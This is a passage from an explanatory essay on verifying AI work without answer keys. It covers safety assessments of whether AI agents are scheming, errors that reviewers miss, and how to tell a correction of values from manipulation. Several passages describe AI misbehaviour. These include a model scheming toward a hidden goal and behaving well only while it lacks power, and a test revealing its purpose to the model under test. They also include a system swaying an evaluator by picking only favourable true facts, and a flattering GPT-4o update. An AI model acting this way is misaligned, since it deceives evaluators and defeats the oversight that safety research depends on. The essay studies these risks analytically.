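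More recent tests have no answer key. Epoch AI now gives models problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved when the test began. By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. For solutions from its own attempts, Epoch links to the Lean proof and the full record of the model's work where these have been published. No model in the test had a published training cutoff late enough for its training data to include a solution. A test like this can measure ability beyond what anyone has yet achieved, as long as somebody can state the problem precisely and check the proof. Without a formal proof, specialists have to judge whether a solution is correct. When OpenAI released its attempts at ten research-level problems in February, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert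 review.

### Waiting to see what happens

Most of the outputs people want to check are not theorems, and the usual way to check expert judgement about them is to act on it and see what happens. Nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed in the luminiferous aether, and physicists eventually abandoned it because of Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues argue from such cases that individual scientists have often judged badly, but science has progressed because later work exposed their mistakes. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology.

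Later outcomes are useful only if people can wait for them and tolerate some failures. If a program handles 300 payments without a failure, its owner can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, since $0.99^{300}$ is about 0.05. That confidence applies only to payments like those 300, not to an attack that nobody has tried yet. And 300 payments are too few to reveal much about a failure that occurs once in a million payments but bankrupts the company.

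Bowkis and colleagues think that errors are especially hard to detect in safety research on advanced AI. Nobody can safely put a powerful system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. If researchers wrongly conclude that the system is safe, they may learn of their mistake only after deploying it.

### Safety research nobody can mark

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. The research leads to an *overall safety assessment*, which estimates the probability that the next generation is not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They argue that the assessment could convince everyone and still be badly wrong, even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

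A task is *fuzzy* if it lacks clear criteria for success, so that reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. People can't write down a precise rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they recognise buses reliably. In a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, human judgement is also systematically flawed. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a much more capable one. A safety assessment depends on many decisions like this, because researchers can't measure a system's aims directly and have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests.

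Training makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an untrained agent's research contains 80 errors of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. If training removes each kind of error at the rate reviewers catch it, 8 of the first kind and 18 of the second will remain. Reviewers would have caught 74% of the original errors, but they will catch only about 35% of those that remain. The research will look much better, but a review that finds few errors will be weaker evidence that the research contains few.

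Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, so a reviewer might not check for it. Agents also produce research quickly, which pressures reviewers to hurry, and agents may eventually use concepts that no reviewer understands.

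Even if each paper is sound on its own, the results are hard to combine because the papers can share an assumption. Suppose researchers start with a 20% probability that a new system is scheming. Ten papers all report reassuring results, and each had a 90% chance of doing so if the system is not scheming and a 50% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to 0.07%.

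Suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the tests would reassure people whatever the system was like. The probability of scheming is then nearly 6%, about 80 times higher. More papers of the same kind wouldn't help. These tests should give a false alarm one time in ten, so after a hundred reassuring results in a row, the most likely explanation is that they can't detect anything, and the probability of scheming goes back up to almost 20%.

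The sign error in OpenAI's manuscripts was a small example of a shared fault. It was easy to trace because two of the manuscripts openly depended on the third. A shared theory, or a habit that agents acquired from the same training data, may be much harder to notice. Researchers could base the assessment on a few key papers to simplify the connections, but they would then have to trust whoever selected the papers.

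Debate doesn't yet solve this problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that debate breaks a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain, connected estimates. Someone still has to judge questions such as how relevant an experiment is. Breaking the claim down helps if these questions are easier to judge than the original one, but Bowkis and colleagues leave open how often that is the case.

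### How much can weaker systems reveal?

The training example can also be used against the argument it illustrates, because the number of errors that escape review falls from 26 before training to 17 after. Training removed a few of the hard errors as well as most of the easy ones. So errors can become more concentrated where reviewers miss them even as fewer go undetected. To show that automated research is more dangerous than human research, one has to show that training *creates* hard-to-catch errors, or that agents produce so much research that the undetected errors add up. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are evidence that training can create hard-to-catch errors, although the evaluators had only minutes for each answer.

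Safety researchers also get some feedback, because people deploy AI systems with limited powers long before trusting them with dangerous ones. The early failures are survivable, and researchers can study them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days. If each generation of agents is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can check their predictions about it while mistakes still do little harm. They can also use AI systems as reviewers, as Epoch did. Bowkis and colleagues concede that bad behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions.

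This is the best reply to their argument, and a good case for moving in small steps and testing predictions at each one. It works as long as weaker systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of stronger ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt they will, and think methods tested on systems weaker than people may stop working on stronger ones. For instance, a system might behave well whenever it has little power because it has had no opportunity to do otherwise. Small steps don't remove this risk if the step that gives a system real power is also the first one on which a mistake can't be undone.

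Researchers can try to measure how many errors would go undetected. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent plant errors in a collection of research papers and another team looks for them with AI assistance. The organisers know where the planted errors are, so they can calculate what share the searchers miss. But planted errors may differ from those that training produces. For example, a method that detected deliberately faulty programs failed on programs that RLHF had made misleading. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing agents on completed research projects, which avoids planted errors but limits the test to questions people have managed to answer.

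### Which changes of mind are corrections?

All of these checks test for *factual errors*, which are mistakes about what an output contains or will do, such as not knowing that a program leaks passwords. An *evaluative error* would be a mistake about how good or bad something is, made by someone who has all the relevant facts. It is much less clear what could reveal such an error.

The Allais paradox is a useful example because people are told every payoff and probability before they choose. In the usual version, they first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Then they choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million the first time and the chance of $5 million the second time. But the second pair is the first with an 89% chance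 of $1 million removed from both options. On the standard theory of rational choice, removing the same thing from both options shouldn't change anyone's preference.

Some people change their answers when they hear this argument. They may have corrected a mistake, or they may have given up a reasonable preference for certainty because the argument was clever. Both interpretations assume the same prizes and probabilities, so learning more about the gambles can't show which is right.

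Armstrong and Mindermann cite other evidence that judgements of this kind vary. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The study attributed the differences to contrasting cultural ideas of what a person is, not to differences in what the participants knew. Other research found that the order of survey questions affects how people assess their own values. People are also partly blind to their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an account of someone's values and mistakes also reflects the culture and personality of whoever produced it, and how the issue was presented to them. They reject the simple solution of asking people which of their choices were irrational, because the answer depends on what happened to them before they were asked.

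Whether the error rate ε is defined depends on the question. Engineers checking whether a program leaks card numbers have a definite error rate, even if nobody can measure it. But if people are asked whether a city should accept more traffic in return for cheaper housing, they have no error rate until somebody decides what counts as a wrong answer. A team that deliberates for a year may reach a different conclusion from people who answered in ten minutes, but calling the team's conclusion more accurate assumes that this sort of deliberation improves people's values.

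One possible rule counts a change of mind as a correction if it results from learning something true. That handles the leaked passwords, but an AI system could pass the test while manipulating people. Suppose there are 50 true facts in favour of a plan and 50 against it. Without saying anything false, a system can win an evaluator's approval by mentioning only the favourable facts, or make her withdraw it by mentioning only the others. Even if the system must mention both sets, somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and in what order she should hear them. One could also count only changes that last, but prejudices can last too.

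Evaluative judgement is still possible, and some cases are clear. Almost everyone would accept a change of mind that came from learning about a leak and reject one that came from being kept awake for three nights. Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence shows disagreement in some cases, but not how common it is in the judgements developers collect. Such disagreement may hardly matter for a request to fix a bug. It matters more when people ask a system for advice on how to live or govern, because its arguments may change what they want. If an evaluator prefers one plan before hearing the system's case and another afterwards, developers have to choose which preference to train on.
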